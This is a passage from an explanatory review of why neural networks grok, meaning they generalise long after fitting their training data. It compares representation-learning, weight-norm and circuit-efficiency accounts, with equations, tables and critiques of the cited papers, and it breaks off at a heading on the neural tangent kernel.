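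The learning rates affected the final structure as well as the timing. In the four-number example, embeddings that learned ten times faster than the decoder formed more parallelograms than embeddings that learned ten times slower.

For the next three sweeps, Liu and colleagues fixed the embedding learning rate at $10^{-3}$. They varied the decoder's learning rate over the same range as before and its weight decay from 0 to 10 or 20. The tasks were addition as regression, addition as classification, and the permutations of three objects. All four phases appeared in each task. A decoder with a high learning rate memorised when its weight decay was low and ended in the confusion phase when its weight decay was high. Grokking always lay between comprehension and memorisation, and they suggest that it is a symptom of badly tuned settings.

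AdamW's weight decay shrinks weights over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which may explain why strong weight decay did the most damage to fast decoders. With $\lambda=10$, this decay time is 10 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$ but 10,000 steps at $10^{-5}$, which could give a slow decoder time to fit the data before its weights shrink much.

### An equation for the race

Baek and colleagues worked out the race for two embeddings that belong together, such as two numbers in the same class. In one dimension, let $r$ be half the distance between them and $a$ the slope of a linear decoder. Gradient flow gives

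$$\frac{da}{dt}=-2\eta_A\,a\,r^2,\qquad \frac{dr}{dt}=-\eta_x\,a^2\,r,$$

where $\eta_A$ and $\eta_x$ are the learning rates of the decoder and the embeddings. The error disappears if the embeddings meet or if the decoder becomes flat, and progress on either one weakens the pressure for the other.

The quantity

$$C=\frac{a^2}{2\eta_A}-\frac{r^2}{\eta_x}$$

stays constant during training, so its starting value decides the outcome. If $C$ is positive, the embeddings meet. If it is negative, the decoder becomes flat while they are still apart. Baek and colleagues equate the first outcome with generalisation and the second with memorisation. When $a$ and $r$ start from normal distributions with mean zero and widths $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_r$, the probability that the embeddings meet is

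$$P=\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sigma_a}{\sigma_r}\sqrt{\frac{\eta_x}{2\eta_A}}\right).$$

Some values show how the two ratios trade off:

| Embedding learning rate ÷ decoder learning rate | Initial separation ÷ initial slope ($\sigma_r/\sigma_a$) | Probability of meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 91% |

Starting the embeddings ten times closer together helps as much as making them learn a hundred times faster.

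The experimental support is weaker than the paper claims. Under the formula, the boundary between generalisation and memorisation should be a constant ratio of the two learning rates, which is a line of slope +1 on logarithmic axes. The paper gives both the predicted and observed slope as −1, with a rule of thumb that the product of the learning rates must stay below about $10^{-7}$ for the model to generalise. That rule implies that a higher embedding learning rate makes generalisation less likely, whereas the formula implies the opposite. Either the paper contains a sign error or the experiments contradict the theory.

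The argument also has a gap, because a flat decoder treats the two embeddings as the same, which is what generalising across them requires. Memorisation results only if the decoder is flat around the training examples but not elsewhere, which is impossible for a linear decoder.

The same researchers also varied the decoder's depth, and this result better fits the idea that the embeddings and decoder compete. Networks could not fit even the training data when the decoder was too shallow. If it was too deep, they fitted the data using disorganised embeddings, and they generalised only at intermediate depths. These experiments used no weight decay by default, but the learning-rate sweeps still included a region where grokking occurred, consistent with Power and colleagues' million-step run.

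### Embedding scale

Liu and colleagues varied the embedding scale by drawing each starting coordinate uniformly from $[-s/2, s/2]$, with $s=1$ as the default. The embedding learning rate was $10^{-3}$, and the decoder's ranged from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$. Smaller $s$ moved runs into comprehension for both regression and classification. Weight decay on the embeddings, which also controls their size, made little difference.

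They explain the benefit of a small scale by analogy with physics, where particles that are close together are more likely to interact and form structures, as molecules do in ice but not in a gas. The analogy doesn't fit their theory, in which the spring-like attraction grows with distance, whereas forces between gas molecules weaken as the molecules move apart. In the theory, two pair sums that start twice as far apart pull on each other twice as hard, so the distance between them halves in the same time as it would from a closer start.

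Whether the effective loss predicts the effect of embedding scale depends on which embeddings it is applied to. The published theory applies it to normalised embeddings, so embeddings that differ only in their initial scale, such as $s=0.1$ and $s=1$, follow exactly the same path. Applied this way, the theory predicts no effect.

For raw embeddings, the grokking rate $\kappa_3$ is proportional to $1/Z_0$, where $Z_0$, the total squared length of the embeddings, is proportional to the square of the embedding scale $s$. Halving $s$ would therefore make the embeddings organise four times faster. That is the right direction, but the factor $1/Z_0$ comes from the division that the researchers added to stop the embeddings from collapsing. Without it, the linear decoder gives a rate that doesn't depend on $s$, so the 2022 theory does not seem to explain its own result on embedding scale.

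A simpler explanation comes from the optimiser. Adam rescales gradients, so each step moves a coordinate by roughly the learning rate as long as its gradient keeps a steady direction. At a learning rate of 0.001, an embedding coordinate needs about 500 steps to change by 0.5, but only 50 to change by 0.05. Smaller embeddings don't have to move as far, so reducing $s$ works much like raising their learning rate. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion by a different argument. It recommends raising the embeddings' learning rate, relative to that of the next layer, in proportion to how large the embeddings are relative to that layer's weights.

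Baek and colleagues' equations suggest a third explanation, under which part of the analogy still holds. The decoder flattens at a rate proportional to $r^2$, so when two embeddings start close together, the decoder hardly changes and the attraction, though weaker, lasts until they meet.

Measuring memorisation time and grokking time at each scale could separate these explanations. Smaller embeddings should delay memorisation if the decoder is what changes, but should mainly make grokking happen earlier if travel distance matters most. The phase diagrams can't distinguish between these explanations because they record only whether the delay exceeds 1,000 steps.

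Embedding weight decay may act too late to have a strong effect. At common settings it takes about 1,000 steps to act, and the competition between embeddings and decoder may be over by then. Shrinking all the embeddings by the same factor also leaves their arrangement unchanged. In the network studied in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, larger initial weights delayed grokking and made the embeddings take longer to organise, but the embeddings still ended in the same two clusters, near +0.4 and −0.4.

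### Batch size

A batch is the set of examples the optimiser uses for one step. In the toy model, a slow decoder led to grokking with small batches and comprehension with large ones. Liu and colleagues compare using small batches to randomly disturbing a crystal as it forms.

AlquBoj and colleagues point to a more specific cause, which is that an embedding receives a gradient only when its symbol occurs in the batch. The decoder receives one from every batch, whereas in the toy model a random batch of five examples leaves out any given number about a third of the time. Small batches would then produce the same competition by slowing the embeddings relative to the decoder.

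They tested this on modular arithmetic with batches of 64, 128 and 512 examples. Networks generalised sooner when the training set covered the symbols evenly than when the researchers chose it at random, and the advantage shrank as the batches grew, as one would expect if missing symbols cause the delay. With a deliberately skewed training set, the networks fitted the data but did not generalise. That result is harder to interpret, because a skewed set also contains less information about some symbols.

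AlquBoj and colleagues also claim that the embedding layer itself causes the delay. A feed-forward network that received $a$ and $b$ as ordinary numbers learned modular addition without any delay, while the same network with trainable embeddings grokked. But the first network's inputs already encoded the order of the numbers, which the second network had to learn. On modular multiplication, where numerical order is of little use, the network without embeddings failed to generalise at all. So the comparison supports the narrower claim that the delay comes from having to learn the structure.

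*Let Me Grok for You* (2025) supports this narrower claim by comparing several fixed input encodings for modular addition. Networks grokked when each number had its own separate input or was represented by a vector taken from a GPT language model. Networks given binary digits improved continuously, and those given Fourier waves memorised and generalised at the same time.

### The transformer

The transformer that Liu and colleagues trained on addition modulo 53, whose embeddings formed a circle when it generalised, grokked when the embeddings and decoder shared the same optimiser settings. To follow the change over training, the researchers measured the effective dimension of the embeddings, which is roughly the number of directions across which they spread. If $\sigma_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, the effective dimension is

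$$e^{S},\qquad S=-\sum_i \sigma_i\log\sigma_i .$$

The effective dimension is $n$ if the variance is equal in $n$ directions and zero in the rest. Over 100 random seeds, it rose until the networks generalised and then fell sharply. This fits the idea that the network finds a structure in a few directions and stops using the others.

A high enough dropout rate in the decoder made the model generalise in under 1,000 steps and removed the grokking phase. Under the criteria above, any run that generalises this early counts as comprehension. The change may also be smaller than it sounds, because the ordinary delay was not much above the limit in an unreviewed replication with the same modulus, 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*. There, a one-layer transformer passed 99% training accuracy at epoch 93 and 90% test accuracy at epoch 1,637.

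The researchers also swept the decoder's learning rate from about $3\times10^{-7}$ to 0.04 and its weight decay from about 0.01 to 30, with no weight decay on the embeddings. Moderate weight decay sped up generalisation considerably, unlike in the toy model. The researchers suspect this is because the embeddings have 256 dimensions here but only one in the toy model, and they leave the question open.

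Their guess is plausible. In one dimension, random embeddings put the pair sums along a line in jumbled order, so the decoder needs a jagged function to memorise the answers. In 256 dimensions, random pair sums lie far enough apart for the decoder to tell them apart and memorise the answers easily, and weight decay then pushes it towards a simpler solution.

### Competing circles

High-dimensional embeddings also contain many possible structures at once. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, studied how a network keeps some of them and discards the rest. They trained a feed-forward network with 128-dimensional embeddings on addition modulo 59. Random embeddings contain a faint version of all 29 possible circles, one for each frequency. Usually three to five circles survived training.

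Circles that started out stronger were more likely to survive, with a correlation of 0.85 between initial strength and survival rate. When Ding and colleagues then made one frequency much stronger than the others in the initial embeddings, it survived nearly every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. These results are good evidence that initial strength influences which circles survive.

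A second predictor was how fast a circle changed in the first few steps. A simple classifier that used both measures predicted survival with 83.8% accuracy. But if three to five of 29 circles survive, always guessing that a circle will die is right 83–90% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless the researchers balanced the two groups.

They also fitted linear differential equations to the strengths of the circles,

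$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}x_j+b_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of circle $i$ and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the effect of circle $j$ on it. The equations matched the first 1,000 steps closely, with some pairs of circles helping each other and others competing. Because the coefficients come from the finished run, the equations describe the competition without forecasting it.

Ding and colleagues explain which circles survive rather than how long the delay lasts, but their work also bears on the delay. When they started a network with only the two circles that had ended up strongest in an earlier run, its test loss fell sooner than in that run. Sorting good structures from bad ones therefore seems to take up part of the training time.

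In the other result, the embeddings were frozen at their random starting values, and the test loss was much lower when they had more dimensions than there were numbers to add. Finding a direction in which $p$ random embeddings follow a given wave means solving $p$ linear equations in $d$ unknowns, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. If $d\ge p$, a solution almost always exists, so every perfect circle already appears in some projection of the embeddings. The transformer for addition modulo 53 had 256 dimensions, which explains why part of its final circle was visible before training. Such networks have to find an existing circle and stop relying on everything else, but their embeddings don't have to build one from nothing.

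Weight decay causes much of this loss of circles. The gradient on the embeddings peaked around step 100 and was close to zero after step 1,000, leaving weight decay as the main force acting on the circles. In runs without weight decay, all the circles survived and the network failed to generalise.

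## The weight-norm account: large weights that shrink slowly

The second family of theories attributes grokking to weights that are too large when the network memorises its training data. On this account, the network generalises only after weight decay has shrunk the weights, which takes a long time. If weight decay is the main force still acting on the network once it has fitted the data, how fast it shrinks the weights may set the length of the delay.

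Liu and two colleagues, all of whom had worked on the effective theory, set out this account in *Omnigrok*. The effective theory applies only to tasks whose ideal representation is known in advance, such as addition, where the numbers lie evenly spaced on a line. They meant the new account to cover images, text and molecules as well.

### Loss at a fixed norm

A network's loss depends on every one of its weights, which makes it hard to picture. Liu and colleagues reduce it to a function of one number, the weight norm $w=\|\theta\|$. For each value of $w$, they look for the weights of that norm with the lowest training loss, and record the training and test loss there:

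$$\theta^*(w)=\underset{\|\theta\|=w}{\arg\min}\;L_{\text{train}}(\theta),\qquad \tilde L_{\text{train}}(w)=L_{\text{train}}(\theta^*(w)),\qquad \tilde L_{\text{test}}(w)=L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*(w)).$$

They train the network as usual, but after every step they rescale all the weights to restore the chosen norm, which is called a norm clamp. They express the norm using the initialisation multiplier $\alpha$, so $\alpha=2$ means weights twice as large as the standard starting weights.

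Plotted against the weight norm, the training loss is shaped like an L. It is high when the weights are too small to fit the data, falls as the norm grows, and then stays near zero. The test loss is shaped like a U, with its lowest point at a norm $w_c$. When the norm is above $w_c$, the network still fits its training data, but in ways that fail on new examples. A network that starts there memorises quickly, but its norm must shrink towards $w_c$ for it to generalise.

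The U describes which solutions training tends to find at each norm. A large norm can't be harmful in itself, because the norm can change a great deal without changing any of the network's outputs. In a network that uses the common ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, one can do this by multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 (leaving aside constant terms). Liu and colleagues call the U shape "empirically common rather than provably universal".

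### How long the shrinking takes

Suppose a network has fitted its training data with weights of norm $w_0$, larger than $w_c$. If weight decay is then the only force left, the norm follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\lambda w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w(t)=w_0\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

Setting $w(t)=w_c$ and solving for $t$ gives the time to reach the bottom of the U:

$$t\approx\frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\lambda}.$$

Time here is continuous. Under AdamW the norm falls by a factor of $e$ every $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, so the number of steps is

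$$n\approx\frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\eta\lambda}.$$

At a learning rate of 0.001, this gives:

| $w_0/w_c$ | Steps at $\lambda=0.1$ | Steps at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,900 | 690 |
| 4 | 13,900 | 1,390 |
| 10 | 23,000 | 2,300 |

Ten times more weight decay makes the delay ten times shorter. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the initial weight norm and $w_c$, so raising that ratio from 2 to 10 makes the delay about 3.3 times longer. Without weight decay the delay is infinite, and a network whose weight norm starts below $w_c$ should have no delay.

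The weight norm often grows while a network memorises, so $w_0$ should be the norm at the end of memorisation, as it is in the delay formula of *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026).

### A student that imitates a teacher

The simplest test trained a small network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Both took five numbers as input, gave five as output, and had two hidden layers of 100 units. The teacher kept its standard random weights. The student trained on the teacher's answers to 100 random inputs and was tested on another 100. Since the outputs are continuous, Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct when its error was below 0.01.

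The two curves had the predicted shapes. Training loss fell until $\alpha$ was about 1 and stayed near zero for larger values. Test loss was lowest at about 1, as expected, since the teacher's own weights have $\alpha=1$.

They then trained students from small and large starting weights for 100,000 steps, with these results:

| Starting weights | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.03$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
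| $\alpha=0.5$ | generalises quickly | generalises quickly | generalises quickly |
| $\alpha=2$ | does not generalise | generalises late | generalises sooner |

In a finer sweep of $\lambda$ between 0.03 and 1, again from $\alpha=2$, the time to 95% training accuracy did not depend on weight decay, while the time to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to it, as the estimate predicts. With the learning rate of 0.0003, and assuming $w_c$ lies at $\alpha=1$, the estimate gives about 2,300 steps at $\lambda=1$ and 77,000 at $\lambda=0.03$.

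The paper says that the optimiser was Adam but not whether the weight decay was decoupled. The delay's inverse proportionality to $\lambda$ suggests that it was, since with an L2 penalty the delay should barely depend on $\lambda$.

The same scaling appeared in Nanda and colleagues' modular addition set-up, where generalisation time was proportional to $1/\lambda$ over roughly two orders of magnitude. Some random seeds consistently took longer than others, but all followed this scaling.

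This is good evidence that weight decay drives the late change. It is weaker evidence for the L and the U, because any process driven by weight decay alone will take a time proportional to $1/\lambda$. Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, which was not about grokking, that found networks with an L2 penalty need about $1/\lambda$ steps to reach their best test performance.

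### Digits, film reviews and molecules

If the account is right, it should be possible to make ordinary networks grok by enlarging their starting weights. Liu and colleagues tried this on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), IMDb (film reviews classified as positive or negative) and QM9 (small molecules with a physical property to predict). For each data set, they first measured training and test losses with the weight norm held fixed at different values. With plentiful data, the two loss curves were similar, so grokking was unlikely. With scarce data, the curves diverged at large norms, so the researchers shrank the training sets as well as enlarging the starting weights.

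| Data set | Training examples | $\alpha$ | Weight decay | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | raised above 1 (9 in the sweep of $\lambda$) | yes | test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted the training set |
| IMDb | 1,000 | 6 | 1 | the network fitted its data within about 100 steps; test accuracy began to rise around step 1,000 |
| QM9 | 200 | 3 | none | test loss fell sharply around step 10,000 |

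The clearest result came from MNIST, using a small feed-forward ReLU network trained with AdamW on squared error. Its generalisation time rose steeply as the training set shrank towards a critical size, much as it does in modular arithmetic. At $\alpha=9$, the time was proportional to $1/\lambda$ for $\lambda$ between about 0.1 and 1. With less weight decay than that, the network generalised sooner than estimated, which suggests that something else also contributed. The researchers suspect implicit regularisation, a tendency of the training procedure itself to produce simpler solutions.

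A reviewer suspected that squared error was responsible for the MNIST result, since classifiers normally train on cross-entropy, which rewards a network for giving high probability to the correct answer. With cross-entropy, the effect still appeared, but it was milder and required far larger weights. Starting from $\alpha=100$ with 200 training examples, test accuracy rose early to 30–40%, stayed there for a long time, and then climbed to about 75%. Chance is 10%, so this network had generalised to some extent before the plateau began.

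The researchers call the IMDb signal weak, and the rise in test accuracy was not sharp. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights, because the two runs differed in weight decay as well. The run without grokking started from standard weights and had no weight decay, whereas the grokking run started from large weights and had a weight decay of 1.

The QM9 experiment fits the account least well. The network with enlarged starting weights and the one with standard weights were both trained without weight decay, which makes the estimate $\ln(w_0/w_c)/(\eta\lambda)$ infinite, yet the first still improved late. Liu and colleagues conclude that an implicit regularisation must exist, but they don't identify it or measure its speed. The experiment shows that large starting weights can lead to late generalisation, but it doesn't establish whether shrinking weights are the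 reason.

### Why ordinary weights are too large for addition

Networks learning modular addition grok from standard starting weights, and networks learning MNIST don't. Liu and colleagues explain the difference by combining the norm with the representation. They argue that $w_c$ depends on how well organised the embeddings are:

$$w_c(\text{disordered embeddings})>w_c(\text{ordered embeddings}).$$

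In ordinary addition with $p=10$, if the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, all pairs with the same answer give the decoder the same input, so it has only 19 cases to learn. With random embeddings, each of the 55 pairs is a separate input, and the decoder needs larger weights to fit them all. In general, the number of cases grows like $p$ for ordered embeddings and like $p^2$ for disordered ones. Standard initial weights suit the disordered embeddings at the start of training, so they are too large once the embeddings become ordered.

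To test this, the researchers built embeddings of every degree of disorder by mixing random and linear positions:

$$R=m\,R_{\text{random}}+(1-m)\,R_{\text{linear}}.$$

The messiness $m$ runs from 0 for a perfect line to 1 for random positions. For each combination of $m$ and decoder norm $w$, they held both fixed and trained only the direction of the decoder's weights for 10,000 steps. This produced a map of training and test loss over $m$ and $w$.

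On this map, the training loss is low wherever the norm is large, almost regardless of the messiness, but the test loss depends strongly on the messiness. While the weights are large, minimizing the training loss therefore does little to tidy the embeddings, even though test accuracy depends on them.

The embeddings become ordered along the boundary between the regions of low and high training loss. Weight decay first moves the network across the flat low-loss region towards smaller norms. At the boundary, the decoder's weights become too small to fit disordered embeddings, and the training loss starts to push the network towards a larger norm and tidier embeddings. The push towards a larger norm offsets part of the weight decay, so the network drifts along the boundary to the ordered solution. This adds a force that the effective theory lacked, which keeps the embeddings moving after the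 network has fitted its data.

The drift also refines the estimate of the delay. Let $L$ be the distance to the ordered solution in the logarithm of the norm, $h$ the distance in messiness, and $\theta$ the angle between the boundary and the norm axis. The network moves at speed $\eta\lambda$ across the flat region, over a distance $L-h\cot\theta$. It then covers the remaining $h/\sin\theta$ along the boundary at the lower speed $\eta\lambda\cos\theta$. Adding the two times gives

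$$t=\frac{L+h\tan\theta}{\eta\lambda}.$$

With $L=h=1$ and $\eta\lambda=0.001$, the delay is 2,000 steps for an angle of 45° and about 6,700 for 80°. More training data makes the boundary less steep, which would explain why adding data shortens the delay.

One published run suggests that the drift matters more than the free shrinking. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, with $\eta\lambda=0.001$, about 8,000 steps passed between memorisation and the drop in test loss. If the norm had shrunk freely for that long, it would have fallen by a factor of $e^8$, or about 3,000, which is more than any working network could lose. For most of that time the training loss was probably counteracting the decay, as it does on the boundary.

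The formula is only a sketch, and the researchers describe this part as a thought experiment. The formula assumes that the decoder adjusts instantly, that embeddings and decoder learn at the same rate, and that the embeddings move in a straight line from random to ordered positions. It also seems to overestimate the critical amount of data. The boundary never reaches the ordered solution with 25 or 35 training examples, but it does with 45 or 55. Since the whole table for $p=10$ has 55 examples, this would place the critical fraction between 64% and 82%, whereas both the effective theory and the networks trained to test it gave about 40%. Real embeddings may need less data because they can take indirect routes that the straight line rules out.

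For MNIST, Liu and colleagues made the same kind of map by mixing the raw images with an artificial input in which every pixel equals the label. When they used all 60,000 images, neither training nor test loss depended much on the mixture. The raw pixels already give a network most of what it needs, so an imperfect representation lowers accuracy by a few points, whereas in modular addition it can leave the network guessing at random.

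### Training at a small fixed norm

The account also suggests that keeping the norm small from the start would remove grokking. Liu and colleagues trained the usual one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. When the norm was unconstrained, it rose at first, peaked during overfitting, and fell below its starting value as the network generalised. They then repeated the run from slightly smaller weights ($\alpha=0.8$) and held the norm at its initial value throughout. Training and test accuracy rose together, and the delay almost disappeared.

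Clamping the norm is an intervention, so its result is stronger evidence than the observation that norm and test accuracy change at around the same time. But the clamp could work in two ways. It could remove the time the weights would otherwise take to shrink, or it could prevent memorisation, because a lookup table for thousands of equations may not fit into weights that small. The network would then have to find the compact solution straight away. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) acknowledges in its review of the evidence that later norm clamps, and networks that grok while their norm rises, make the norm's causal role harder to defend.

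### Which solution gives more for the same norm

The second reading assumes that the general solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) turned this assumption into a theory with testable predictions in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. In their usage, a circuit is a mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into logits. A network on the way to grokking contains a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and its logits are the sum of their outputs.

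Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct logit grows relative to the others, so larger logits reduce the loss even after the network reaches perfect training accuracy. Larger logits require larger weights, which weight decay opposes. A circuit's efficiency is the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm. When the two forces on each circuit balance, the more efficient circuit is stronger. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to develop, the network first memorises and then gradually shifts its weight norm from the memorising circuit to the generalising one.

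Which circuit is more efficient should depend on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit has to store every training example, so as the training set grows, it needs a larger norm to produce the same logits. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer for new examples, so it needs no extra norm. At some critical training-set size, the two circuits are equally efficient. Weight decay favours the generalising circuit when the training set is larger than this and the memorising circuit when it is smaller.

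Varma and colleagues checked this by isolating the memorising and generalising circuits in transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They compared networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorised, with networks trained on large parts of the addition table, which produced nearly all their logits through the Fourier solution. For a fixed logit, the norm of the memorising networks rose with the number of training examples, while that of the generalising networks stayed flat. However, the norms varied widely between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks had smaller norms than some of the generalising ones.

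The most surprising prediction is that a network that has already grokked should lose its ability to generalise if it is trained further on fewer examples than the critical number, because memorisation then becomes the more efficient option. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained transformers on all 12,769 equations and then continued on small subsets. Test accuracy stayed high on the larger subsets and fell to almost zero on the smaller ones, with a sharp transition between them, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The transition came at the same number of examples whatever the strength of the weight decay. The theory predicted this too, because stronger decay penalises both circuits alike. Ungrokking also occurred in many of the nine other tasks they tried.

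This result distinguishes the efficiency argument from the effective theory. Embeddings on a perfect line satisfy every parallelogram equation, no matter how few the training set requires. With too little data, the effective loss neither pulls the embeddings towards the line nor pushes them off it, so a network that has already found the structure should keep it. Its collapse suggests that weight decay works against the general solution when data are scarce.

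The theory allows a network trained near the critical size to end up with a mixture of both circuits. To look for one, the researchers trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 equations. At least six settled at partial test accuracy after a delay, including one at 83%. Others stayed at middling test accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully.

The two experiments give different critical sizes. Networks that had already grokked kept a test accuracy of about 70% with 800 to 1,000 equations, but a network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. The researchers conclude that a single critical size is "an oversimplified concept", since the starting weights affect which circuits a network learns.

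Efficiency explains why a network eventually prefers one solution, but not how long the switch takes. Varma and colleagues separately assume that the generalising circuit is learned slowly. In their illustrative simulation, they model each circuit as a fixed lookup table with an adjustable strength, and they choose the generalising circuit's starting values to make it slow. When both circuits learned equally fast, test loss fell at the same time as training loss. They leave the cause of the slowness as an open question. They suggest that large starting weights may be responsible in tasks such as MNIST, but they expect some other cause in modular arithmetic.

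They also call the theory's dependence on weight decay its biggest limitation, because networks can grok without weight decay. They speculate that gradient descent has a similar bias of its own, which adds to the effect of weight decay.

### A case one can solve exactly

The estimate $\ln(w_0/w_c)/(\eta\lambda)$ treats all the weights as free to shrink. A small example from Musat shows why they aren't. The model $\hat y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is trained only on 1 + 1 = 2. Every pair of weights with $w_1+w_2=2$ fits this example perfectly, so the solutions form a line. Starting from $(-1,1)$, training moves the weights to about $(0,2)$ within a few steps, which gives the right answer for 1 + 1 but ignores the first number. Weight decay then moves the weights slowly along the line towards $(1,1)$, which is both the solution with the smallest norm and the rule for addition.

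The slow part is easy to solve. The training loss depends only on the sum of the weights and exerts no force on their difference $d=w_1-w_2$. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ and small $\lambda$,

$$d(t)=-2e^{-\lambda t},\qquad \text{test error}=\tfrac12 d^2=2e^{-2\lambda t},\qquad \|\theta\|=\sqrt{2+2e^{-2\lambda t}},$$

where the test error is the mean squared error over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution.

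The test error falls to 1% of its initial value after a time of $2.3/\lambda$, as the norm falls from 2 to 1.42. The simple estimate for that drop in norm is only $0.34/\lambda$. It has the right dependence on $\lambda$ but is too short by a factor of nearly seven, because the training example fixes the sum of the weights and only their difference can decay.

Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives this for linear models in general. Only the part of the weights that can change without altering the training predictions contributes to the slow fall in test error. With momentum and weak regularisation, the time scale is $(1-\beta)/(\eta\lambda)$, where $\beta$ is the fraction of the previous step that each new step retains. The factor $1-\beta$ appears when the decay is part of the gradient, because momentum then accumulates the decay over many steps. At the common value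 $\beta=0.9$, the process is ten times faster than without momentum.

The example also has no plateau, unlike grokking, because its test error starts to fall at once and keeps falling at the same relative rate. A plateau appears only if a score with a threshold, such as accuracy, hides the early progress. Slow decay can therefore explain late generalisation without explaining a long period in which test loss doesn't improve.

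### What the theorems establish

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that the same two stages occur in a wide class of models. The weights follow gradient flow on a training loss $F$ with weight decay,

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\nabla F(w)-\lambda w,$$

where $w$ now stands for the whole vector of weights. The theorem describes the limit in which $\lambda$ becomes very small.

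Over any fixed stretch of time, the path approaches the one the weights would take without weight decay, which ends at a solution that fits the data (or at least at a local minimum of the loss). In a large network such solutions are not isolated, but form a surface. The second stage takes place at times of order $1/\lambda$. Measured in the slow time $\tau=\lambda t$, the weights then follow

$$\frac{dw}{d\tau}=-P_w\,w,$$

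where $P_w$ keeps only the directions along the surface. The weights move in whatever direction reduces the norm fastest without disturbing the fit. In the example with two weights, this is the motion along the line towards $(1,1)$.

The proof does not depend on a particular architecture or on large starting weights, so it is much more general than the argument from the L and the U. It requires a smooth loss, a surface of solutions without singular points, and weights that stay bounded without weight decay. The last condition excludes classification with cross-entropy whenever a network can fit its training data perfectly, because the weights would then grow forever. Most grokking experiments on modular addition are of this kind. The theorem guarantees only that the end point is one where the norm stops changing along the surface, which need not be the fitted solution with the smallest norm.

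Boursier and colleagues illustrate the theorem by filling in missing entries of a matrix. They generated a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, meaning that every row is a combination of three patterns, and trained a product of two smaller matrices on half of the entries. With $\lambda=0.001$, the training loss dropped to near zero by time 1, while the reconstruction still mixed many patterns. From about time 100, all but three patterns faded. By about time 10,000, the product matched the original matrix, including the entries left out of training.

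They also write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur in regression without weight decay. The QM9 experiment looks like a counterexample, since it used regression without weight decay.

Musat independently reached the same conclusion. He proved that a network that starts from a perfect fit stays arbitrarily close to the set of perfect fits if $\lambda$ is small enough. Near this set, the gradient of the training loss becomes perpendicular to it, so the loss only keeps the network close to the set, while weight decay can move it along the set. In small networks trained on modular addition, he compared the actual updates with the direction that reduces the norm fastest along the set. The two matched most closely while the networks were generalising.

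His second contribution is an explicit equation for the embeddings in his two-layer model, where the decoder adjusts instantly. Let $E$ be the matrix of embeddings, $X$ the training inputs, $Y$ the targets, $\sigma$ the activation function and $H=\sigma(XE)$ the hidden activations. With $A=(HH^{\mathsf T})^{-1}$, the embeddings move according to

$$\frac{dE}{d\tau}\approx X^{\mathsf T}\!\left[(AYY^{\mathsf T}AH)\odot\sigma'(XE)\right]-E,$$

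where $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The last term shrinks the embeddings. The first rearranges them so that a decoder with smaller weights can still fit the data. Weight decay has disappeared from the equation because it sets only the unit of time: $\tau$ is $\lambda t$, up to a constant factor. It therefore determines how fast the embeddings become organised, but not the path they take.

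### Why a smaller norm need not mean a smaller test error

Neither theorem covers test examples, and Boursier and colleagues state that their result does not by itself imply any improvement in test loss. In the example with two weights, weight decay would increase test error if the true rule were $y=2x_2$ instead of addition. The training example would be the same, so the weights would take the same path. They would reach the correct rule, $(0,2)$, within a few steps, and weight decay would then slowly move them away from it. Test error would rise from 0 to 2 while the training fit stayed perfect.

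A smaller norm helps only if small weights can express the true rule. For the table with missing entries, there is a mathematical reason to expect this. Minimising the squared norm of the two factors also minimises the sum of the singular values of their product (the strengths of its separate patterns). This favours a matrix with few patterns, and the original had only three. For modular addition, the support is empirical, comes from Varma and colleagues' measurements, and holds only when there is enough data.

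Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, try to connect weight norm to generalization with a theorem that bounds test accuracy. If a network fits its training data with a small norm, and its loss is not too sharply curved at those weights, then small changes to its input have little effect on its output. It therefore gives the right answer on test examples that are close enough to a training example, and this distance grows as the norm falls. The argument is reasonable for images of digits, because similar images usually show the same digit. It doesn't help with modular addition, because the training examples closest to 3 + 5 share one of its numbers, such as 3 + 6, and always have a different answer.

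They also compared when the weight norm fell with when test accuracy rose. On both MNIST and modular addition, the norm usually began to fall first, and the two did not move together. One would expect this lag if weight decay first has to carry a network across a flat region, but it makes a falling norm a poor signal of when the network begins to generalise.

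## The training-regime account: features that are nearly fixed at first and change later

The third family of theories attributes the delay to the network's features, which hardly change while the network fits the training data and change substantially only later. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, call the early stage lazy and the later one rich. They argue that large initial weights delay generalisation by keeping the features nearly fixed, which several other factors can also do.

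### The neural tangent kernel

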